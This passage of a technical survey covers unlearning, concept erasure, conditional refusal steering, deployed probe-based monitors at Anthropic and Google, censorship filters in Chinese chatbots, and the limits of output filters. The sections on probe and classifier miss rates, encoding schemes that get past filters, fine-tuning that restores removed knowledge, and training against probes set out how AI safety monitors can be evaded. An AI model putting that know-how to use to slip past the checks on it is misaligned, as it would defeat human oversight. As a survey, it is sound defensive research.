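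Other vectors had side effects related to their meaning. With a vector for positive sentiment, the share of negative sentences that Zephyr labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%, compared with 77.1% for a random vector. A vector for requests to name a capital city made Zephyr much more likely to answer a bare country name with its capital (24.6% before, 69.0% after), but Zephyr lost the few correct answers it had given on antonyms. Random vectors can also do damage. In one run with a random vector, 93% of Mistral-7B's answers for positive sentences were neither "positive" nor "negative".

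A variant of the method trains the model to ablate v from its representations of text on the topic instead of adding it. With a random vector, this removed almost none of the model's knowledge of the topic. With the refusal vector, Llama's WMDP score fell to 38.4%, but its refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9% and its MMLU score dropped by almost 9 points.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

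Knowledge that RMU appears to remove can return during ordinary training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026), RMU lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on the biology part of WMDP from 83.2% to 44.1%, but 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3%. The paper also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated text restored knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. Unrelated text can't teach a model virology, so in those cases much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

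Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove a capability repeatedly. He worked with DistilGPT-2, a very small model with 82 million parameters, and chose the ability to give a false answer when a prompt asks for one. Each cycle had three steps:

1. Sparse autoencoders on two layers identified features that were much more active on 1,000 deceptive statements than on 1,000 truthful ones.
2. Kapelko ablated up to 50 of those features, choosing the number so that general language ability stayed above a set limit.
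3. He fine-tuned the model on the deceptive statements for five passes and measured it again.

Over ten cycles, his deception score fell sharply after every ablation but returned to its old level or higher within a few passes. Meanwhile, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 41.5 is equivalent to choosing among 41.5 equally likely tokens.

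Kapelko concludes that deception is entangled with the model's general language ability, but his experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Most of the rise in perplexity came during fine-tuning, and fifty passes over 1,000 false statements could make a small model worse at Wikipedia text without any ablation. He acknowledges that he ran no control with random features. The return of the capability is also less surprising than it looks, because he trained the model to lie after every ablation. To show that the ability had survived in the weights, he would have to compare how fast it returned with how fast a model without it learns from the same statements. The deception score measures how active certain features are, so it only indirectly measures whether the model lies.

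One of his failed attempts is relevant to any block that relies on a fixed list of features. At first he kept ablating the features he had found in the first cycle, but the first round of fine-tuning changed the model's representations so much that the old dictionary no longer fitted them, and perplexity rose as high as 120.

### Changing refusals for one subject

Developers sometimes want to remove a refusal rather than knowledge. A medical chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that a general assistant declines. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether that can be done for one subject at a time. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to refuse less in a single domain, either cybersecurity or public safety, and then measured refusals in seven domains. These are the refusal rates for Mistral-7B:

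| Domain | Before | After the cybersecurity change | After the safety change | Safety change with containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
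| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The cybersecurity change spread mainly to safety. The safety change spread to almost every other area, and it left Mistral refusing fewer cybersecurity requests than safety requests, even though it didn't target cybersecurity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety change also cut cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13% and bias refusals from 100% to 62%. MMLU scores hardly changed, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of the models whose scores on a sample of MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%.

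The researchers tested whether overlap between representations could explain the pattern. They ran 200 prompts from each domain through the unaltered Mistral model and recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 5. For each of the two target domains, they found the main direction along which these states vary and measured its cosine similarity with the states from the other domains. The cybersecurity direction was closest to the safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with all the other domains.

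This matches the spread of the damage, but two interventions are too few to show that overlap predicts the spread. Toxicity doesn't fit well, since Mistral's refusals in that domain barely changed after the safety intervention. The training prompts might also explain the spread. The safety prompts came from general collections of harmful requests, which another language model had sorted by domain, so some may have resembled prompts in the other domains.

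To keep the loss of refusals from spreading to other domains, Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of refusals from those domains, along with some harmless requests and answers. Mistral recovered all of its lost cybersecurity refusals, but less than a third of its lost bias refusals. Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, which would produce this sort of spread. The spread suggests that a developer who trains a model to refuse one more topic should also check its refusals on other topics, though this experiment only tested removing refusals.

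### Erasing objects from image generators

The effects of erasure are easier to see in image generators than in language models, because a classifier can check whether a picture contains a horse far more reliably than a judge can decide whether an answer contains forbidden history. Developers erase objects, artistic styles or nudity from image generators, usually by changing the weights and sometimes by intervening while the model runs.

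*You Can't Have It Both Ways* compared thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with horse, dog, cat, bear and castle as targets. For a horse, the test prompts either named it, gave only its usual context, such as a jockey at a racetrack, or named a related animal such as a donkey. The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods:

| Method | Target missing when named | Target drawn from context alone | Related objects still drawn |
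|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

After the milder methods removed "horse", prompts for a jockey could still produce horses, while the stronger methods also damaged the model's ability to generate donkeys. None of the thirteen methods both removed the named target more than 90% of the time and kept more than 80% of related objects. Results also varied widely between targets. UCE's leakage averaged 10.5 points with a standard deviation of 23.4, which is only possible if nearly all the leakage came from one of the five targets.

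The paper also estimated how much each target overlaps with related objects. Castle had the lowest overlap (0.27) and dog the highest (0.89). After STEREO erased castles, the model still drew 32% of related buildings, but after it erased dogs, the model drew only 1.8% of related animals. For the other three targets, the percentage fell in between and decreased as overlap increased.

Five more targets, tested with four methods, gave a much weaker trend. The share of related objects that survived fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The overlap score also depends on the model and the step of the drawing process at which it is measured. Castle scores 0.77 at an earlier step and 0.72 in a newer model. The paper relies on the order of the targets, which is more stable than their scores.

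Its lower bound on the damage is γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L, where γ is the average shift in the activations for other concepts, κ is the overlap, ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and L is how sharply the pictures respond to a shift. The proof assumes that a successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region, even one produced by a prompt about a donkey. An edit that used other information to tell donkeys from horses might escape the bound.

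Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark of 5,056 prompts by combining 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. They tested six erasure methods and found that erasures were often both too narrow and too broad. For example, models still drew a red bird after "bird" was erased, and could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. Erasing a general category had almost no effect on its members. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced a vehicle at least 91% of the time, compared with 96% before the edit.

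Properties of the erased object also moved to other objects in the picture. For example, when the couch was erased and the prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant could turn blue. The second object took on the first one's property in about 35% of pictures from the original model and in 52% to 62% after erasure. A language model could make a similar error if it lost an event but kept its date or death toll and attached them to a different event. Frank's results from Qwen3-8B look similar, but nobody has tested whether they have the same cause.

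The two studies report different amounts of damage beyond the target. Saha and colleagues found that UCE lowered accuracy on everything outside the target from about 92% to 67%, while in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* it preserved 99% of unrelated objects. This may be because Saha and colleagues asked for unusual combinations, such as small red wooden cars, and an edited model may fail on those sooner than on plain objects.

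Erasing an object's 63 variants one after another removed it more thoroughly than erasing all of them at once. But this comparison measured only how thoroughly the object was removed, and each further erasure could also damage something else.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure could work. It could make the model less likely to produce the concept at all, or it could interfere with the internal guidance that connects the prompt to the picture. In the second case, the model could still contain the concept, and a different prompt might produce it, as "jockey" does. They also found a tension between keeping side effects small and resisting prompts designed to bring the concept back.

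For a language model, a question about tanks in Beijing in June 1989 that doesn't mention Tiananmen would be the equivalent of the jockey, and a question about Kent State would be the equivalent of the donkey. Unlearning studies that report only WMDP and MMLU scores don't test for either.

### Whether absence from the start avoids the damage

If damage comes from altering representations the model has already formed, leaving the material out of the training data should avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

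Their filter first counts the keywords in each document and passes any document with fewer than two. The rest can go to a small classifier, which checks whether they are about the target. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more keywords, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

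The filtered models scored at about chance on questions that make the model judge each possible answer separately, and they showed no loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a method related to representation misdirection that trains a model so that its hidden states on harmful text are at right angles to their old values.

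This is much better evidence of missing knowledge than a low test score. However, even the unfiltered model knew little about the topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the biology part of WMDP. They point out that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also made harder versions of the test.

The shortcut also casts doubt on very low scores after unlearning. A model with no knowledge of biology could in principle reach 46% with it, so a model that drops close to 25% may have lost both the facts and the ability to handle the questions. Representation misdirection could easily cause this, since it disturbs hidden states whenever the subject comes up.

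The claim that filtering does no damage applies to abilities unrelated to the filtered text. Knowledge of related topics is more likely to be lost, because a filter removes whole documents and each covers more than one topic. In the final training phase, adding the classifier reduced the share of removed documents from 9.36% to 4.96%, so it cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98% of the target documents, its precision is 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

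Filtering therefore avoids the damage that editing causes, but the topic is still entangled with others, now in the documents instead of the hidden states. A filter for the Tiananmen crackdown would also remove histories of China, biographies of its leaders and perhaps guidebooks to Beijing. A model trained on what remained might know less about all of these subjects. It might also invent an answer when asked about the crackdown, as one Chinese model did about Liu Xiaobo. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical models trained with and without documents about a political event, so the size of either effect is unknown.

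Replacing the missing facts with false ones doesn't seem to help. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the final training phase. This slightly slowed later attempts to restore the knowledge, but it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess well.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

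Labelling errors are a serious problem for filtering, because a few missed documents can teach a model much of what the filter was supposed to keep out. Shilov and colleagues train on the unwanted material but try to store it in one place. They reserve a small part of the network for it, such as one attention head of 32 and 64 MLP units of 2,048 in each layer. Training then depends on the label:

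- Text on the unwanted topic can change only the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly about something else passes through the network with the reserved part set to zero, so the rest learns to do without it.
- Text with an uncertain label can change everything.

After training, they permanently set the reserved part to zero. The method improves on filtering in how it handles the uncertain text. In tests with a small bilingual model, text in the unwanted language mostly changed the reserved part even when it was mislabelled, presumably because building on knowledge already there is easier than starting again elsewhere. Less of the unwanted language leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

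In a larger test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared this with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of ability on other subjects, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. This was also true when the other subjects were limited to those close to biology. Their method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

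They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or their own method. Deleting the reserved part therefore made the knowledge about as hard to restore as if the model had never seen the articles, while RMU left most of it easy to recover. Kapelko's experiment has no such comparison.

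This method has to be in place from the beginning of training. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks called experts. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains only the copies on hazardous text, and only the originals on general text, with the copies switched off. It also trains the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them. The developer can then delete the copies to make a public version and keep the full model for authorised users.

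In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered the biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts of the network that REX never changes, so Jin and colleagues finish with a light round of RMU.

The same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that brought the RMU model back to 78.3% raised the REX model only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But in the REX procedure, the developer puts the copied experts back before fine-tuning, so that they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, and deletes them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version has no copies to put back. The comparison shows that a developer can continue training without restoring the knowledge, but not that the public version would resist fine-tuning by others.

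### When the missing facts arrive in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed particular facts but left the models able to read and reason about the subject, so anyone who connects such a model to a search engine can get it to discuss the missing topic.

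Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, because it disrupts how they process the subject wherever the facts come from. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. None of them resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues think this weakness could be useful to companies that keep their weights private. A company could train a model without the hazardous facts, keep them in a separate database, and give the model access to it only for trusted users.

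## Detecting a topic and blocking the answer without removing the knowledge

A developer who filters a topic out of the training data may still need to block answers about it, because a search engine can supply the missing facts. Several designs block answers without removing the model's knowledge. In these designs, one component detects the topic and a separate rule determines how the system responds. They differ mainly in how far inside the system the detector is.

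### Filters around five Chinese chatbots

The outermost detectors handle only text. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for them in Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, they used a script to enter every question five times on each website, in a new chat each time, with web search available.

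They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers. By comparing what the server sent with what the page displayed, they could work out the stage at which an exchange had stopped. They found blocks in three places:

- **Input**: the server rejects the question before any search or answer.
- **Search**: the service stops before or after it fetches web results, but before it sends any of an answer.
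- **Output**: the server sends some or all of an answer, and the page then hides it or replaces it with an error message.

The percentages below, some of them calculated from the paper's counts, cover all the blocks that each service made.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Blocks before the answer began | Blocks at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 21% | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | 47% | 53% |
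| DeepSeek | 88 | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | 74% | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 89% | 11% |

Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks imposed from outside the model, so their table leaves out evasive or slanted answers from the model itself. Doubao may have given such answers to some of the other 226 questions, despite its low total.

Input filters gave the same result in all five runs in every service except Baidu-Chat, which had only one input block. The other four services all blocked the question of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 when the script asked it in Chinese. Output filters were much less consistent. Counting each service and language separately, they blocked 349 questions at least once but only 29 of them every time, probably because the model words its answer differently in each run while the question stays the same. One of the 29 was DeepSeek's block on "Who is the leader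 of China?", which the model can hardly answer without writing "Xi Jinping".

When Qwen got the same question, its server sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi, but the page displayed only a warning about inappropriate content. The cut-off answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as their ordinary ones. Baidu-Chat's server sent whole answers, but the page sometimes displayed only a word or two. Services that blocked an answer after a search had already sent the search results to the browser.

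These leaks are direct evidence that the model behind an output filter can write what the filter blocks. They are weaker evidence that the facts are in the weights, because the model may have taken them from the web. DeepSeek provides clearer evidence because it usually skipped the web search, and 11.7% of its tests without a search still ended in an output block. However, a blocked answer may have contained only a name rather than a frank account of a forbidden event.

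DeepSeek's website showed no warning when it blocked a question at input, and Doubao displayed its stock refusal as an ordinary message, so users could mistake either for the model's own refusal. However, part of DeepSeek's censorship seems to be trained into the model, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*.

### Probes on a deployed model

A filter that does more than match keywords is usually another language model, and running one on every conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe needs much less because it reuses hidden states that the main model has already computed. It turns them into a score, and if the score passes a threshold, a rule outside the model blocks the answer. The probe doesn't change the model, so when the score stays below the threshold, the answer reaches the user unaltered. The topic's representation must be intact, because a probe can't detect a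 topic that the developer has erased from the model.

Anthropic built such a system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that uses the hidden states from every layer of Claude to score each token as the model writes. During training, they average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. For example, a token that scores 8 among fifteen zeros gives an average of only 0.5.

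Training such a probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

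The probe does not make the final decision on the exchanges it flags. It passes them to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The table compares this system with the three Anthropic tried before it. A serious failure means an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

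| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The new system clearly uses less compute. Its improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears in the paper's main comparison, which uses a rate of 0.38% from an earlier publication. In the table, the new system refuses somewhat more traffic than the two before it. The 0.05% rate was measured over a month in which the system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any, and it includes correct flags.

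The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's failure rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. When the probe alone was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat, about 1.4% of a fixed set of some 7,000 past attack attempts succeeded against it. The Haiku classifier had a similar result, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which are closest to the blocked subject.

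Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it read the user's prompt. They report that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini.

Their main problem was long inputs. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches the request, but some of the 900,000 harmless tokens will score high too. The probe they selected computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Lower is better for all scores in the table, and the two Gemini models are used as classifiers for comparison.

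| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe, highest tokens | 1.88% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
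| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |

The selected probe performs comparably to the language models and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its error is somewhat higher, at 2.64% against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, on Kramár and colleagues' combined score, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. It also missed 42% of a set of deliberately disguised attacks, while Flash missed 21%. The best arrangement used both, with Flash handling the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. This gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars overlap.

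The probe needs a second check because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million prompts are attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Anthropic's figures from real traffic show a similar pattern. Its probe escalated 5.5% of conversations, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the conversations the probe escalated.

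### Steering only when a condition is met

A probe can also trigger an edit. The clamp on Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature acted on every token of every prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add the refusal vector only when the hidden state resembles a blocked category. They call the method CAST:

h′ = h + f·αv.

Here v is the refusal vector, α is its strength and f is a switch set to either 0 or 1. To choose the value of f, CAST projects h onto a condition vector c, which represents the blocked category. It then computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection and compares it with a threshold θ.

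For example, let c be (1, 0) and θ be 0.5. A prompt with the hidden state (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so f = 1 and the method pushes the model towards refusal on this and every later token. A prompt at (1, 4) has a similarity of about 0.24, so f = 0 and nothing changes. In real models, a category can lie on either side of the threshold depending on the layer. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was therefore to act when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

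To find v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. For c, they compared 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories with harmless ones. In both cases, they took the main direction along which the two groups' hidden states differ. A search then chose the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the groups. The tests used 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

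| Model | Harmful refused, no steering | Harmful refused, CAST | Harmless refused, no steering | Harmless refused, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

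When CAST isn't triggered, it leaves the hidden states unchanged, so performance on arithmetic and general knowledge can suffer only on prompts that trigger it by mistake. AlphaSteer aims to be just as selective, but it varies the strength of its steering instead of switching it on and off. However, the low rates of mistaken refusal come from an easy test. The harmless prompts were general instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and few would be close to a harmful category.

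Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. A developer can combine them into rules, such as refusing if the prompt concerns hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except the chosen subject, which would suit a health assistant. The model then also refused kinds of request that were absent from the examples, such as gambling and financial advice. Rules that added refusal for some subjects while removing it for others were less effective, because the two changes can conflict.

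### Restricting a model to chosen tasks

Companies often want this reversed kind of rule, so that a shopping assistant doesn't write code or poetry. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared ways to impose it in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2026). For the main comparison, they used Mistral-7B and two sets of tasks: language tasks such as summarising and judging sentiment, and technical tasks, namely mathematics and describing what a program computes. They permitted one set at a time and took the examples of what to refuse from the other.

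Five of the six methods were an instruction in the system prompt, fine-tuning on example answers and refusals, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, circuit breaking, and fine-tuning followed by circuit breaking. The sixth was a small non-linear probe that takes the hidden states of all layers as input and classifies whether the model may answer. In the table, "wrongly refused" is the share of permitted requests that the model refused, and "unfamiliar refused" is the share of forbidden requests of kinds not in the training data that it refused.

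| Method | Language tasks: wrongly refused | Language tasks: unfamiliar refused | Mathematics and programs: wrongly refused | Mathematics and programs: unfamiliar refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
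| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every method except the system prompt blocked at least 95% of the forbidden requests that resembled its training examples. The methods differed on forbidden requests unlike those examples. Fine-tuning missed most of these when the permitted tasks were about language, but it did much better in other tests with more varied examples of refusal. It also raised the quality score on permitted language tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, because it taught the model how to do them. A probe can't improve the answers this way because it doesn't change the model that writes them.

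No method was best on both counts, and results varied widely between tasks. For instance, the probe's false refusal rate on language tasks averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The probe did poorly in small models, possibly because their shorter hidden states pack information more tightly. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available, since circuit breaking was hard to tune and its results could change sharply after a few more training steps.

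They also measured how training changed the hidden states. Fine-tuning and preference training made only slight changes, mainly to the last tokens of the prompt in the deeper layers. Circuit breaking changed the hidden states throughout. All the trained methods adjusted the model through the same kind of small add-on to its weights, so the size of the add-on can't explain the difference. This is fairly good evidence that training a model to decline can leave its processing of the question almost unchanged. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a coming refusal can be detected at the end of the prompt. But the training here was light, and months of commercial training may change more.

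### Where a topic ends

All these detectors need a boundary, but most topics don't have a clear one. If the topic is the Tiananmen crackdown, a question about the square's opening hours is off topic, but a question about Chinese student movements since 1919 could be classified either way. Lee and colleagues found that confining a model to one subject worked better when the subject was more distant in meaning from the others, so hate speech made a cleaner category than legal opinions. The Chinese services' boundaries also differ between languages. Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty at input in English, but usually answered them in full in Chinese.

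False alarms therefore mostly affect people with legitimate questions close to the topic. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Their method of setting the threshold allows for this by treating a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as serious as one on a security question. This weighting may be reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users, few of whom work in security, but the probe would flag about one in fifteen of a security teacher's questions.

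A second check helps when it can use a narrower criterion than the topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a system at OpenAI, where a fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology and a slower one then examines it for harm. Most biology questions pass. A ban on discussing a historical event has no narrower criterion, since the authorities want the event itself blocked. A second classifier could only apply the same vague topic boundary more carefully.

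Developers can easily correct errors of this kind by moving a threshold or refitting a probe, without retraining the model. But these blocks are weak once the weights are public, because the knowledge stays in the model and anyone running it can leave out a probe or steering code as easily as a filter.

The designs aren't specific to weapons or hacking either. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, relays a warning by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel that as AI gets better at refusing to do harm, it will also get better at stifling ideas that threaten only those who make the rules. Cheap probes probably add to that concern, since a company could block a new topic without paying to retrain the model.

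### What an output filter cannot guarantee

Better classifiers miss fewer answers that should be blocked, but there are reasons to think that no filter on meaning can catch them all. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) treat censorship as a function that returns a text unchanged if it is in a permitted set P and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They distinguish rules about wording, such as a list of banned terms, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud. Three arguments concern what such a function can achieve.

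Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, implies that a filter can't always determine whether a program in a model's answer is malicious. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. Strictly, this applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that real computers fall outside it. They point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice.

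Their central theorem concerns text of limited length. It rests on the idea that what a text conveys depends partly on what its reader already knows. Suppose that a filter permits text A and forbids text B, but the reader and the model share a convention under which A stands for B. Then A conveys the forbidden content, and a filter based on meaning should forbid it too. If the filter cannot determine which convention is in use, any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one. The only consistent choices for P are then the empty set and the set of all texts, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

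The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the model can apply any reversible transformation of text that a user specifies, the filter doesn't know the transformation, and the filter judges only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that existing models may not meet the first. Cunningham and colleagues' measurements support that doubt. Two ways of working around their older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But the losses differed widely, and more capable models may lose less.

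Permitted answers can add up to something forbidden, and a filter that judges each answer separately can't detect this. Rules about wording have the same problem. It matters less when the user must already know how to combine the answers, because someone with that knowledge may gain little from the model.

A service can still guarantee what any one answer contains by returning only answers from an approved list, but this gives up most of what makes a language model useful. Access controls can limit which users and tools the model serves. The strict theorem doesn't apply to a filter that judges the question and answer together, though the other two arguments do. Switching to such a filter roughly halved Anthropic's rate of serious failures. Glukhov and colleagues leave out methods that use internal representations because they doubt that a trained detector can offer guarantees. Probes can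 therefore lower the failure rate, but they don't provide the certainty that the theorem rules out. For a topic block aimed at ordinary users who don't try to get around it, the failure rate matters much more than the theorem.

### When a probe's score becomes a training target

The probes at Anthropic and Google send their scores to a rule outside the model, and nothing carries a score back to the weights. Training against a probe adds that connection through the loss:

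L = L_task + λs(h),

where s(h) is the probe's score for the hidden state h and λ sets how much it counts. Training then rewards the model for altering what the probe reads, whether or not the concept disappears.

As with adversarial concept removal, a low probe score after training against the probe is weak evidence that the concept is gone. The training can still improve behaviour, as it did in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* when the researchers kept updating the probes. Better behaviour is what matters most to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model stopped representing the harmful content.

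Circuit breaking also trains on hidden states, but without a detector's score. As Yunis and colleagues apply it, the loss for a forbidden request is

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the hidden state before training and h′ the one after. If h is (3, 4), moving it to (−4, 3) brings the loss to zero. Training has to turn the whole state away from its old direction, and changing only the part that a probe reads would not be enough. For permitted requests, another term penalises any movement. The method's good results on unfamiliar forbidden requests suggest that training on internals can generalise beyond its examples.

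Further training could make a probe outdated, as happened to Kapelko's dictionary of features, even if the probe is never used in the loss. The probe therefore has to be refitted and its errors measured again for each new version of the model.
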